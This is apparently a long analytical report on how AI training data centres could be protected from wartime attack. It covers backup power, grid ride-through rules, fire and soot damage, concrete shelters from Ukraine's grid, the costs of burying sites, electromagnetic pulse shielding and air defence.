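A site may also have to run on backup power to leave grid electricity for the public. On 2 July 2026, during a heatwave, the grid operator PJM warned large customers in parts of its area that it might tell them to be ready to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes. ReliabilityFirst reports that PJM did not end up doing so. A government at war could order sites to use their own generators for days at a time, and a training site with weak backup would then have to stop even if it had not been attacked.

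A mix of grid and gas power, with batteries to cover the switch from one to the other, looks like the best choice for a site that must keep training. It costs more and takes longer to build, and it helps only while the two supplies stay physically separate, since a fire in shared switchgear would cut off both.

### Fire, soot and water

An explosion damages what is near it, but smoke and water travel further. How far smoke can reach depends on how the hall gets its cooling air.

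Yandex cools many of its servers with outside air, which fans draw through filters and blow past the racks. This method is cheap and works well in a cold climate, but in a fire the same fans can draw smoke across every circuit board in the hall. Specialists whose interviews Meduza republished explained that soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, and that the conducting lines on a modern board are so close together that small particles can bridge them, causing short circuits that can burn out the board. Combustion products also corrode the metal, so a board may work when staff first test it and fail later.

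Whether or not this happened to Yandex's supercomputers, the operator of an air-cooled hall has no good way to keep smoke out. Leaving the intakes open may let smoke in and will clog the filters as they catch it, but closing them cuts off the chips' cooling, so the chips have to shut down almost at once.

Sealed liquid cooling avoids most of this problem because smoky outside air never has to touch the boards. The specialists thought liquid-cooling components would be better protected in a fire. But many liquid-cooled racks still use fans for memory and power supplies, and some systems release the liquid's heat into the air of the hall. Yandex began adding cabinets of this second type to existing halls in 2026. If those halls take in outside air, smoke can still reach the electronics. The source of a hall's air therefore matters more for fire protection than whether the chips have cold plates.

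Liquid cooling depends on pumps, leaves little time to respond when they fail, and can leak onto the equipment it cools. On balance it still seems safer for a training site under attack, because an operator can back up the pumps with batteries and fit leak sensors, but cannot quickly clean soot from thousands of boards.

Water from sprinklers and fire hoses runs through cable openings into lower floors, and it can carry soot and salts into rooms that the fire never reached. It added to the damage at Amazon's sites in the Emirates. Equipment is more likely to survive getting wet if it is already switched off, because there is no current to cause a short circuit. Staff who can quickly cut power to one hall may save its equipment without cutting power to the others.

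Some data centres use gas instead of water to put out fires. The gas works by filling a closed room, and it can escape if there is a hole in the roof or wall. A system that works well against an electrical fire may therefore be of little use after an explosion, so the operator needs fire crews and water as a backup.

### How training sites disturb the grid

Large data centres can also cause the kind of disturbance they need protection from. On 22 July 2026 a conductor came loose on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let a joint overheat. Protective switches isolated the line within about a twentieth of a second, as they should have, but data centres across the area still disconnected from the grid.

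PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, reported that about 2,970 megawatts of load first switched to backup power in response to the fault. That drop in demand on the grid raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to switch. PJM put the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two preliminary figures. The event was the largest of its kind in PJM's history. Earlier losses, in July 2024 and February 2025, were about 1,500 megawatts each.

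The grid coped with the loss. Frequency rose from 60 hertz to 60.092, and PJM had supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, well inside the 30 that the standard allows. But the lost load was less than 4 percent of the system total at the time, and the rest of the grid was healthy. A smaller grid, or one already damaged by an attack, might not handle the same loss as easily. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), such losses happen within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond.

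It was sensible for each data centre to disconnect, since its settings protect its own equipment. But PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu complained that the sites are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early. Grid operators want them to "ride through" a brief fault, which means staying connected, or at least returning promptly, while the batteries cover the dip. This would also help the sites in a war, when damaged lines could cause many dips in an hour. A site that switched to its generators each time would burn fuel and risk a failed start with every transfer.

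Most of these events involved data centres in general. Training adds another problem because its chips work in step. When they pause to exchange gradients, their power use drops at the same time and then jumps back. For an Nvidia H100, the drop is about 80 percent and almost instantaneous, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a job on 50,000 of them could drop 28 megawatts at a time. Power use also rises steeply when a job starts and falls steeply when it ends or fails. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) notes that sudden changes in power use can cause twisting vibrations that endanger generators.

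*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) adds that the newest campuses concentrate hundreds or thousands of megawatts of synchronised load at one substation, with equipment designed for smoother industrial demand. It is uncertain how serious this problem becomes at full scale, because the chips of a whole campus may not all work on one job, and small delays between buildings would smooth the swings in demand. But NERC has observed significant oscillations from large loads, so the concern is not based only on simulations.

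Engineers can smooth the power swings at several points. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists changes to the training software, limits built into the chips, and energy storage in the racks. The EasyRider prototype uses rack storage, so when the rack's demand falls by 80 percent, the power it draws from the grid declines gradually over tens of seconds. Such a device should also help on-site turbines. It gives generators some time to adjust, but it can't replace the demand lost when a site goes offline for hours.

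### Rules for large computing loads

Regulators are only beginning to require any of this. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC examined about 33,000 megawatts of operating data-centre load and found that the industry's models could not predict how 77 percent of it would behave in a disturbance. The May 2026 alert that followed set out seven "essential actions" for grid companies, including better data on battery settings and on-site generators, but carried no penalties for ignoring them. A trade group for data-centre developers replied that the guidance should respect the limits of their equipment and not single out one industry.

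In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent the commission proposals in November. The first set was not due to include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. Utility Dive's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026) quotes PJM's David Souder telling an August meeting that such rules need to be in place before the load connects. He is probably right, since it is easier to specify settings for a new site than to change them at hundreds of existing ones.

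Texas is further ahead. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reports that a NERC working group wants to use the Texas rules as a baseline for the continent. The rules cover the return of load as well as its loss, because a site that resumes drawing power too fast can cause a new disturbance. A site that stays off the grid too long can also overload lines or upset frequency, according to slides by ESIG, a group of grid engineers.

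### Why a second power feed helps less than it seems to

The dependence of a site on several parts at once has a simple arithmetic. Suppose that a site needs power, cooling, a network and intact halls, and that each survives an attack with probability 0.9. These numbers are invented. If the four parts fail independently, the site keeps working with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

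The site fails about one time in three, although each part alone looks fairly safe. Now the operator adds a second power feed that also survives with probability 0.9. Both feeds fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so power survives with probability 0.99, and the site with probability

0.99 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.72.

Even a perfect power supply would raise the figure only to 0.73, so after the second feed, the next improvement should go to another part. Duplicating cooling in the same way would raise the figure to about 0.79.

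It is doubtful that two feeds would fail independently in an attack, since they may run through the same trench or depend on the same distant substation. Suppose each feed still fails with probability 0.1, but half of that risk comes from events that take out both. Power then survives with probability of about 0.95 and the site with about 0.69, so the second feed brings only about half the gain it would if the feeds failed independently. Such links can be hard to see. In the Virginia event, many separately owned data centres disconnected from the grid within two minutes, and the first group's disconnection caused the second group's.

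Shared causes can also make the simple product too low. If all four parts always survived or failed together, the site would work with probability 0.9. A single large explosion comes closer to that case than four separate accidents do. A shared cause matters for protection when it can disable both a part and its spare, because the operator then loses the benefit of the spare.

Unlike an accident, a peer adversary can look for the weakest part of a site, and may move on to cooling once power is hard to disrupt. The probabilities then depend on the defender's choices, so multiplying fixed numbers gives at best a rough guide. It is therefore better to bring all the essential parts up to a similar standard before spending heavily on any one of them.

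### Designs that keep a site running

American Security Project describes a fully fault-tolerant data centre as one that duplicates everything, including the AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, so few developers of frontier training sites would buy a complete duplicate and leave its chips idle. Duplicating only power and cooling should cost less than $12 billion, the combined figure for buildings, land and utility works.

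Duplicate power and cooling systems are worth the money only if they are separate from each other. The two power feeds should come from different substations, enter the site at different points and end in switchgear divided by a fire wall. Cooling pumps and pipes should also be split into at least two groups. Realistic tests can reveal links between the duplicates that don't appear on drawings. NERC recommends testing a new site at full load and at no load, and with voltage 10 percent above and below normal, while the computing equipment is installed and running.

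Dividing a site into compartments limits how far a fire can spread. Each hall should have its own air supply, drains and electrical isolation, so that crews can shut off and flood one hall while the others keep running, as some of Yandex's modules at Kaluga apparently did. This is harder in training clusters because thick bundles of cable must pass between halls, and every opening needs a seal that stops smoke and water. Separating the halls also does little to keep a synchronous training run going unless the software can continue with fewer chips.

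Closed air circulation is the best protection against soot because it recirculates the hall's air through heat exchangers and needs only a small filtered supply from outside. For operators who keep outside-air cooling, automatic dampers and smoke detectors at the intakes are cheaper but less effective. They work only if the chips slow down or stop as the dampers close.

Valves, breakers and pumps should also have manual controls that work without the site's computer network, in case an intruder or a damaged cable disables it. The site then needs staff who know how to use these controls and a safe place for those staff to wait out an attack. A site that runs with very few staff may have nobody available to operate the controls.

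Operators should also plan an orderly shutdown. On a warning, the software saves a checkpoint and the chips reduce power in steps, so that the grid and any on-site turbines don't see a sudden drop in demand. The pumps keep running until the chips are cool. Staff then close the air intakes and disconnect the halls they expect to lose, and the remaining backup power goes to data storage, communications and fire protection.

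Such a shutdown costs little compared with the damage it can prevent. If a gigawatt of servers and networks costs $26 billion and lasts five years, a day of idleness wastes about $14 million, and a six-hour shutdown about $3.6 million. In a long war with six-hour alarms every day, the site would lose a quarter of its computing time.

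## Concrete, burial and shielding against electromagnetic pulse

A missile that comes through the roof can destroy a training site's chips even if the site has shut down properly. Structures that can keep some weapons out range from steel mesh around a transformer to a hall cut into a mountain, and their cost rises steeply with the size of the weapon they have to stop.

### Screens and barriers

The cheapest measures protect outdoor equipment. Sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with rock) catch fragments from a near miss. A net or metal screen on a frame makes a drone explode a few metres short of its target, so the equipment behind it faces fragments and a weaker blast instead of a direct hit.

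Some Russian data centres were already protecting their outdoor equipment before the October strikes on Yandex, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. After the strikes, operators began hanging anti-drone nets. According to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground*, the government's new protection measures could raise providers' prices by up to 10 percent.

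Nets do little against missiles, and every drone that hits a net tears a hole that someone has to mend before the next drone arrives. Antoniuk also describes a leaked document in which the Russian oil company Rosneft conceded that such defences could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris. Nets work better in front of a stronger barrier. 112.ua (2025) reported an attack in Ukraine that damaged the net, but the concrete behind it kept debris off the transformers.

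A net may be the best available cover for cooling machinery. Chillers and cooling towers need a large flow of outside air, so they would overheat in a closed concrete box. An operator can put walls around them and a net over them, and keep spare units elsewhere.

### Ukraine's concrete shelters

The best wartime evidence on partial protection comes from Ukraine's electrical substations, which Russia has attacked since October 2022. In 2023, Ukraine set three levels of protection. Level I uses sandbags and gabions to stop fragments. *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports this level of protection at 90 facilities. Level II is a concrete structure around a single large transformer, built to withstand attack drones. Level III is a much heavier permanent structure meant to survive direct hits by individual missiles.

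Level II shelters have mostly worked. Serhii Sukhomlyn, who heads the state agency that built some of them, said they had withstood strikes at more than 14 substations. He has an interest in praising the shelters, but a parliamentary commission that sharply criticised their prices also found only one recorded case of a missile piercing a finished Level II shelter and destroying the transformer inside. *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the outlet Business Censor, reports both accounts. Missiles and drones destroyed several more transformers whose shelters were unfinished.

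It is less clear how many hits a shelter can take. Energy minister Denys Shmyhal told parliament that some had survived up to 20 hits by Iranian-designed Shahed drones, according to UNN's *Almost all substations in Ukraine have received 2nd level protection*. Sukhomlyn told 112.ua that Russia launched up to 20 drones a day at one substation, and five or six of them hit. In NV's *Ukraine secures dozens of power substations* (2026), he spoke of days with up to 12 direct hits. Shmyhal's higher figure may combine several attacks or include drones that missed.

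The prices vary even more than the hit counts. Shelters ordered by the grid operator Ukrenergo cost about 120 million hryvnias per transformer on average, or about $2.9 million. Those ordered by the state agency cost between 200 and 500 million hryvnias, and the commission judged those prices to be three to four times the market level. Shmyhal's figure of less than $3 million matches Ukrenergo's. He compared it with the price of one Patriot air-defence missile, about $3 million according to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*. Unlike a missile, which can be fired only once, a shelter can take several hits. But it protects only one transformer, so the comparison makes shelters look like better value than they are.

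Level III failed. The agency signed 22 Level III contracts worth 98.26 billion hryvnias and 22 Level II contracts worth 19.3 billion, so protection against missiles cost about five times as much as protection against drones. Foreign donors did not want to pay for an untested design, and the work stopped. By late 2025 the structures were between 10 and 56 percent complete. The agency had spent about 16 billion hryvnias on them in 2023 and 2025 alone.

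Level II looks cheap for a training site. Ten transformer shelters at Ukrenergo's price would cost about $30 million, less than a tenth of a percent of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt site. Even if American labour and building rules made them ten times as expensive, they would cost less than 1 percent of that estimate. It would also be wise to build them before the site opens, because crews have to switch off a transformer while they work around it, according to Ukrainian News' *Over 50% of energy facilities have anti-drone protection installed*. NV reports that work at 22 substations took two years.

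Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, the former head of Ukrenergo, said in November 2025 that more than 70 of the company's 160 to 180 large transformers were under concrete. He thought those could carry all or nearly all of Ukraine's electricity consumption, because the full set can carry two or three times that amount (Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters* (2025)). A training site with spare transformers could likewise shelter only as many as it needs to run at full load.

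The shelters saved transformers, but Russia turned to power plants and to smaller substations near the front, and the winter of 2025–26 brought long outages. Ukrenergo has since started building "Level II-plus" protection, which also covers a substation's main control nodes.

### Reinforced halls

Putting a thick roof over a whole chip hall is a bigger job than enclosing a transformer. Sukhomlyn thought protecting a large thermal power plant this way would take about five years and a structure like the one over the Chornobyl reactor, and called it completely unrealistic. A training campus covers a comparable area. But a developer can design the roof into a new building, whereas Ukraine was trying to protect old plants while they were running and under attack.

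By a rough estimate, the concrete itself would be affordable. If a gigawatt campus has 300,000 square metres of roof, and reinforced concrete costs $2,000 per cubic metre in place, including stronger columns, a roof one metre thick would cost $600 million, or about 1.6 percent of the price of the site. The roof area and the concrete price are both guesses, and the true cost could easily be several times higher. A roof like this weighs about 2.5 tonnes per square metre, so it would be very hard to add to an ordinary warehouse-style building later.

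A reinforced hall should stop most attack drones and the fragments of a missile that lands nearby. A peer adversary's missile would still get through if it carried a large warhead designed to penetrate concrete. Reinforcing the hall also doesn't protect the cooling plant outside or stop the air intakes from drawing in smoke. Protection against drones is still worth having because drones did all the documented damage to data centres in the Gulf and at Yandex.

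### Burial: the claim and its basis

Hendrycks and colleagues consider burial in *Superintelligence Strategy* and reject it. They write that building a data centre underground can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and can raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. They give no source or calculation for either figure. The claim also supports their wider argument that rival states should agree not to build such fortifications.

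The claim that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build is hard to test because nobody has buried a site of this size. Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary gigawatt site takes 1 to 3.6 years, so the claim implies 3 to 18 years for a buried one. Specialists agree that burial would add time. Maksim Lagutin, a Russian data-protection consultant, told the Moscow City News Agency that an underground site would probably take longer and need more complex engineering, but he did not say how much longer.

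Fitting out an underground data centre may take longer than excavating it. At 100 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt of computing requires 10,000 racks. If each rack needs four square metres, including its share of the aisles, and the halls are eight metres high, the halls would occupy 320,000 cubic metres. The ice-hockey cavern at Gjøvik, Norway, built for the 1994 Winter Olympics, has a volume of about 140,000 cubic metres. Electrical rooms, pumps and tunnels could triple the volume needed, but miners already excavate caverns on that scale for hydroelectric plants. Fitting out would be slower because thousands of tonnes of equipment would have to pass through the same few tunnels.

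UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground* reports that underground data centres cost 30 to 40 percent more to build than ordinary ones. Kommersant reports a similar figure of 40 percent, but its experts said most of the difference was in running costs. For sites in former Siberian mines, the analyst Eldar Murtazin expects costs to rise by at least two to five times because of groundwater, geology, and the need to run cables and fibre deep underground (Delo.ua's *Путин приказал строить дата-центры в угольных регионах РФ*).

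Burial raises the cost of the building and its connections but not of the chips. The table applies these estimates to Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt for buildings, land and utility works.

| Assumption, for one gigawatt | Buildings, land and utilities | Servers and networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary site | $12 billion | $26 billion | $38 billion |
| Burial adds 40 percent | $16.8 billion | $26 billion | $42.8 billion |
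| Burial multiplies cost by five | $60 billion | $26 billion | $86 billion |
| What a $300 billion total would require | $274 billion | $26 billion | $300 billion |

For a one-gigawatt project to cost $300 billion, burial would have to make the building about 23 times as expensive, and no published estimate comes near that. A much larger project could easily reach that figure. Five gigawatts would cost about $190 billion above ground, mostly for chips, and $430 billion underground on the highest of these assumptions. Several hundred billion dollars is therefore a plausible total for a very large buried project, but it would be misleading to quote it as the added cost of burial.

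Existing underground data centres are far too small to show whether large AI training sites could be built underground. Kommersant cites Pionen, a former nuclear shelter 30 metres under Stockholm, which has operated for more than 15 years at just over one megawatt. The Lefdal Mine in Norway is one of the largest. Its owners have advertised room for about 200 megawatts, but the installed load has been much lower. Lefdal takes its cooling water from the adjacent fjord, an option few sites have.

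Delay looks like a stronger objection to burial than money. If the record for IT power at one site kept doubling every ten months, it would grow about 28-fold during four extra years of construction. The pace may well slow, but Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a buried site would be very hard to enlarge. They also point out that a rival could sabotage it during its long construction.

### Bringing in power and getting rid of heat

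Supplying power to a buried gigawatt site is easier than removing its heat. Two or three high-voltage cable circuits can carry a gigawatt through a narrow tunnel, and the transformers can also go underground. Nearly all of that energy then has to return to the surface as heat.

Cooling a buried gigawatt site with air would require impractically large shafts. If the air warms by 15 degrees Celsius as it passes through the halls, removing a gigawatt of heat takes about 55,000 cubic metres of air per second. Even with air moving at 10 metres per second, the shafts would need a combined opening of 5,500 square metres, which is most of a football pitch.

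Water carries far more heat in the same space. With a rise of 10 degrees, the flow is

1,000,000 kW ÷ (4.18 kJ per kg per °C × 10 °C) ≈ 24,000 kg per second,

or 24 cubic metres per second. At 3 metres per second, this fits through one pipe about 3.2 metres across, with another for the return. Engineers could build that. But the pipes have to end at cooling towers, large banks of fans, a river or the sea, and those are as exposed as at any other site.

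Underground tanks of chilled water could absorb the heat only briefly. To keep computing for a day without its surface equipment, the site would need about a million cubic metres of cold water, roughly three times the volume of the rack halls.

An attacker who can't reach the chips can therefore still stop the training run by destroying the cooling equipment. The owner then loses fans, towers and pipework instead of $26 billion of servers, and can restart once the cooling equipment is replaced. So burial does much more to shorten reconstitution time than to keep training running, and it shortens that time only a little unless the owner keeps spare cooling equipment within reach.

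### Fordow

The best-known recent attack on a deep site was on Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, by most estimates 80 to 90 metres down. On 22 June 2025, American B-2 aircraft dropped on it twelve of the heaviest conventional penetrating bombs in the American arsenal, each weighing 13.6 tonnes. The Pentagon said the bombs went in through ventilation shafts.

Published assessments of the damage differed widely. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged with low confidence, in an early report that was leaked, that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months. The CIA's director said that key sites would take years to rebuild, and the Pentagon later estimated the setback at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer working, because they spin too fast to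 survive the vibration from the strikes. None of these judgements was based on an inspection of the halls.

Depth did give Iran's Fordow plant considerable protection. Ordinary bombs and missiles could not have reached it, and Israel, which had been striking Iran for more than a week, left it to the Americans. Only the United States was known to have a bomb large enough to threaten it and an aircraft to deliver that bomb. A buried training site would force an attacker to use scarce weapons and fly close to the target, where air defences have a better chance of stopping the aircraft. This is a real advantage against a peer adversary, but it ends if the adversary develops a similar bomb or is willing to use a nuclear weapon.

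Depth did not keep the enrichment plant working. Chips have no fast-moving parts, so a shock that wrecks a centrifuge might leave most chips intact, especially in racks on shock-absorbing mounts. But the shock would damage pipes, pumps and optical connections, and a leak could flood a hall. A gigawatt site also needs much larger openings than an enrichment plant, and its designers would have to space them apart and put bends and blast doors behind them.

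At Natanz, another underground Iranian plant, Israeli strikes on 13 June had destroyed the electricity supply on the surface. Grossi said at first that the sudden loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges below. The agency then found signs that bombs had also hit the underground halls directly, so nobody can tell how much damage the power failure alone did. Chips should withstand a sudden power loss better than centrifuges, as long as the cooling pumps have battery power.

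### Russian and Ukrainian building plans

In late October 2026 Russia's digital ministry published recommendations that divide important data centres into three classes, according to The Insider. The top class covers sites whose loss would disrupt the work of the state for an hour or more. The ministry recommends putting new sites in this class underground or in bunkers, and making existing ones harder to see from the air and protecting them with layers of defence, including reinforced structures. Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* adds that the governor of Kemerovo, a coal region in Siberia, proposed using worked-out open-pit mines.

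The minister, Maksut Shadayev, told a conference in November that he would rather see companies go underground than move abroad, Vedomosti reported. He said specific projects were already under way but did not name them. His ministry is to draw up support for builders, such as cheap loans, by the end of the year, according to Kommersant. The state telecoms company Rostelecom was in talks with the mining company Nornickel about an underground site, CNews reported.

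The only project with published figures has a budget that looks too low. A builder in Omsk says it has finished the preliminary design of a data centre under a 160-metre office tower, with 4,200 racks for AI, 100 megawatts of recovered heat and a budget of 15.58 billion roubles (CNews). An ordinary 100-megawatt site would cost 120 to 130 billion roubles at the average cost that UA.News gives for Russian data centres, 1.2 to 1.3 billion roubles per megawatt. The Omsk budget is about an eighth of that and also has to cover the tower.

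Experts cited by UA.News expect Russia to build 5 to 10 underground data centres by 2031, each of 5 to 10 megawatts. Together they would total at most 100 megawatts, about a tenth of the capacity of one of today's largest AI sites. Sites that small could protect payment systems and government records, and perhaps a cluster the size of Yandex's three supercomputers. CNews reports that Rostelecom wants reserve centres that could restore digital services after the main sites are damaged, which is much easier than continuing a large training run.

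Ukraine has finished some underground work, though for electricity rather than computing. Ukrenergo has put one substation in a concrete bunker and is building a second, at tens of millions of dollars each, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks* (2026). It has nearly 100 key substations and can't pay for the rest by itself. Aris (2026), in *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes*, gives a total of about $100 million for roughly 100 substations. If each bunker costs tens of millions, that total can't be right, because 100 of them would cost at least $2 billion.

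| Project | State of the work in the latest reports |
|---|---|
| Ukraine: concrete shelters for large transformers | More than half covered by the end of 2025, more since |
| Ukraine: structures against missiles (Level III) | Halted, none finished |
| Ukraine: Ukrenergo's underground substations | One finished, one under construction |
| Ukraine: two underground substations in Zaporizhzhia | Close to completion in July 2026 |
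| Ukraine: Vodafone's underground data centre | Plan presented in June 2026 |
| Russia: Rostelecom and Nornickel | Talks |
| Russia: Omsk data centre | Preliminary design |
| Russia: data centres in coal regions | Government programme due by the end of 2026 |

The table's entry for the Ukrainian data centre comes from Interfax-Ukraine's *Vodafone mobile operator to build underground data center in Ukraine* (2026), which gives no capacity, depth or opening date. Delo.ua reports that Ukraine's government is also considering underground space for some of its own systems, alongside cloud services and sites abroad. Neither country appears to have finished a new underground data centre since the strikes began.

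### Electromagnetic pulse

An electromagnetic pulse is a burst of radio energy strong enough to drive damaging currents through electrical equipment. The most powerful source is a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, which causes no blast on the ground but sends a pulse to everything within line of sight. For an explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres, that means everything within about 2,200 kilometres of the point on the ground directly below. One explosion could affect many data centres, including sites that a developer had spread across a continent so that no single event would disable them all.

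The pulse has three parts, called E1, E2 and E3. E1 rises within a few billionths of a second and can reach about 50,000 volts per metre. It threatens electronics mainly because attached cables act as antennas and carry the surge inside. E2 resembles the effect of nearby lightning, and ordinary surge protection protects against much of it. E3 lasts from seconds to minutes and drives slowly changing currents through long power lines. These currents can overheat transformers and collapse the grid's voltage.

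At a training site, E1 could damage power supplies, network ports and the small computers that control pumps and breakers. The AI chips are probably safer because they sit inside metal cabinets behind several stages of power conversion, but no public test appears to have exposed a modern AI rack to a full-strength pulse. E3 would hardly affect the chips, but it could cut off grid power for days or longer. A site running on its own gas turbines, disconnected from long lines, would avoid most of that.

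Real-world evidence of damage from electromagnetic pulse is limited and mostly old. In 1962 an American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out some streetlights in Honolulu, about 1,400 kilometres away. In 1989 a solar storm, whose effects resemble those of E3, the slow component of the pulse, blacked out Quebec within about 90 seconds. Today's electronics run at much lower voltages than those in use in 1962 and may be easier to damage.

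Experts disagree about how severely a pulse would affect the grid. A commission set up by the US Congress warned in 2008 of a catastrophic and very long loss of power. The Electric Power Research Institute concluded in 2019 that one explosion could black out a region but would probably destroy few large transformers. Utilities fund the institute and would have to pay for protection, which is a reason for some caution, but the institute tested real equipment and modelled the grid in more detail than the commission did.

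In 2019 the US Department of Homeland Security published guidelines that let owners choose among four levels of protection according to how long an outage they can accept. Level 1 is for owners who can accept long outages, and relies on cheap precautions such as surge protectors and spare equipment. Level 2 adds better filters and surge arresters for owners who can accept outages of hours. Level 3 is for those who can accept only minutes, and calls for shielded racks, rooms or buildings with at least 30 decibels of protection. Level 4 follows the military standard, with about 80 decibels, for systems that can be down only for seconds.

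Each 20 decibels of shielding cuts the field strength by a factor of ten. At 80 decibels, a pulse of 50,000 volts per metre falls to 5 volts per metre inside the shield. At 30 decibels, it falls to about 1,600, which is still strong but far less likely to destroy equipment.

To reach the highest level of shielding, builders weld steel sheet around the whole room and put a filter on every wire that enters. Optical fibre needs no filter because it does not conduct electricity. Air vents need metal honeycomb, so a liquid-cooled hall with few vents is easier to shield than one that draws in outside air. Burial alone is not enough because, although rock weakens the pulse, power cables and metal pipes can carry it underground.

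The federal guidelines give no price for anything the size of a training campus. Advocates of shielding often estimate that it adds a few percent to the cost of a new building, and that shielding an existing one costs much more. If full shielding added 5 percent to the $12 billion per gigawatt for buildings and utility works, it would cost $600 million per gigawatt. The shield also needs regular testing, because a corroded door seal or one unfiltered cable can defeat it.

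Most training sites should probably stop well short of Level 4. A training run can resume from a checkpoint, so it can tolerate an outage of hours, and if a rival set off a nuclear weapon over another country, AI training would matter much less in the war that followed. Filters on the power supply, surge arresters, shielded cabinets for the controls and a stock of spare control units cost far less than a steel-lined hall. They also give some protection against lightning and small, short-range non-nuclear pulse devices, which an attacker could use without starting a nuclear war.

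## Air defence, and who provides and pays for it

Nets and concrete roofs have to withstand every weapon that reaches them. Air defence can stop weapons before they arrive, but most countries reserve it largely for the state, and armed forces do not have enough even to protect their own bases.

### Layers of air defence

Defenders first have to find the weapon. Radar can detect a high-flying missile from hundreds of kilometres away, but the curve of the Earth hides low-flying ones until they are much closer. A radar on a 20-metre mast can detect a cruise missile flying at 50 metres only within about 48 kilometres. At 250 metres per second, the missile covers that distance in just over three minutes. Small drones are easy to mistake for birds, so defenders add cameras, microphones and receivers that pick up the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

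Jammers drown out the radio link between a drone and its operator, or the satellite signals the drone navigates by. One jammer can affect many drones at once, but it doesn't stop a drone that steers by its own camera. Guns fire cheap ammunition over a few kilometres, though the rounds and the wreckage fall on whatever lies below. Interceptor drones and small missiles reach further. Patriot batteries can stop aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles, and the American THAAD system stops ballistic missiles higher up and further away.

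Protection against small drones alone takes a lot of equipment. *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a US Congressional Budget Office study, lists the equipment for a military base five miles long and five miles wide: four radars, 12 systems that detect and jam radio signals, four interceptor systems, 16 handheld jammers and a command system to link them. Most training campuses are smaller but would need the same kinds of equipment.

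### What could reach the interior of the United States or China

Being on home soil, the protection described in the Modern War Institute analysis, helps more against missiles than against small drones, which have a short range but can be launched from nearby. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in lorries and used them to attack air bases thousands of kilometres inside Russia. A peer adversary with agents in the country could do the same, and might be able to deny responsibility for a while.

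Small drones therefore look like the most plausible airborne threat to a site deep inside either country, especially in a crisis short of war. They carry only a few kilograms of explosive, so nets and concrete work well against them. After a surge of unauthorised flights over sensitive sites, US agencies signed a memorandum on countering small drones in November 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

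Long-range attack drones like the Shahed have a range of about 2,000 kilometres, far too short to cross the Pacific, so China would have to launch them from ships or from a country near the United States. A Chinese submarine or bomber would also have to come close to North America to launch cruise missiles. American forces already operate from Japan and the western Pacific, within range of much of eastern China. In a conventional war, Chinese sites near the coast would therefore be considerably more exposed than American sites in the interior.

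Intercontinental ballistic missiles can reach any site in either country in about half an hour. Those that the two countries are known to deploy carry nuclear warheads, and a government that detected an incoming missile could not tell if it was conventionally armed, so such an attack on a data centre is plausible only if nuclear war is already close. Hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, have intercontinental and shorter-range versions. The shorter-range ones threaten sites near a front, such as those in Japan or eastern China, much more than sites in the American interior.

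The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors for intercontinental missiles, built to stop a small attack by a country like North Korea. President Trump's planned Golden Dome system would cover the whole country. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that such a system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in space making up about 70 percent of the acquisition cost. The Pentagon's estimate is lower. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes CBO's explanation that the Pentagon may be planning a more limited system, or expecting other budgets to pay for part of it. The general in charge has said that outside estimates in general rest on wrong assumptions about a largely classified design. A developer choosing a site today can't count on Golden Dome to protect it.

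### What a company may lawfully operate

In the United States, the owner of a data centre may watch a drone but generally may not stop it. Radar, cameras and microphones need no special permission under counter-drone law. It is less clear whether owners may use radio receivers, because federal rules published in July 2026 omit them from the list of clearly allowed equipment, and wiretapping law may apply. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) asked the government in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* to permit receivers that gather only data such as a drone's position and speed.

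They have a good case, because another federal proposal depends on the same technology. In May the Federal Aviation Administration proposed letting owners apply for flight restrictions over their sites, provided they can receive the identification signals that drones broadcast. Hostile operators are the least likely to broadcast these signals, so an owner who can receive nothing else would be most likely to miss hostile drones.

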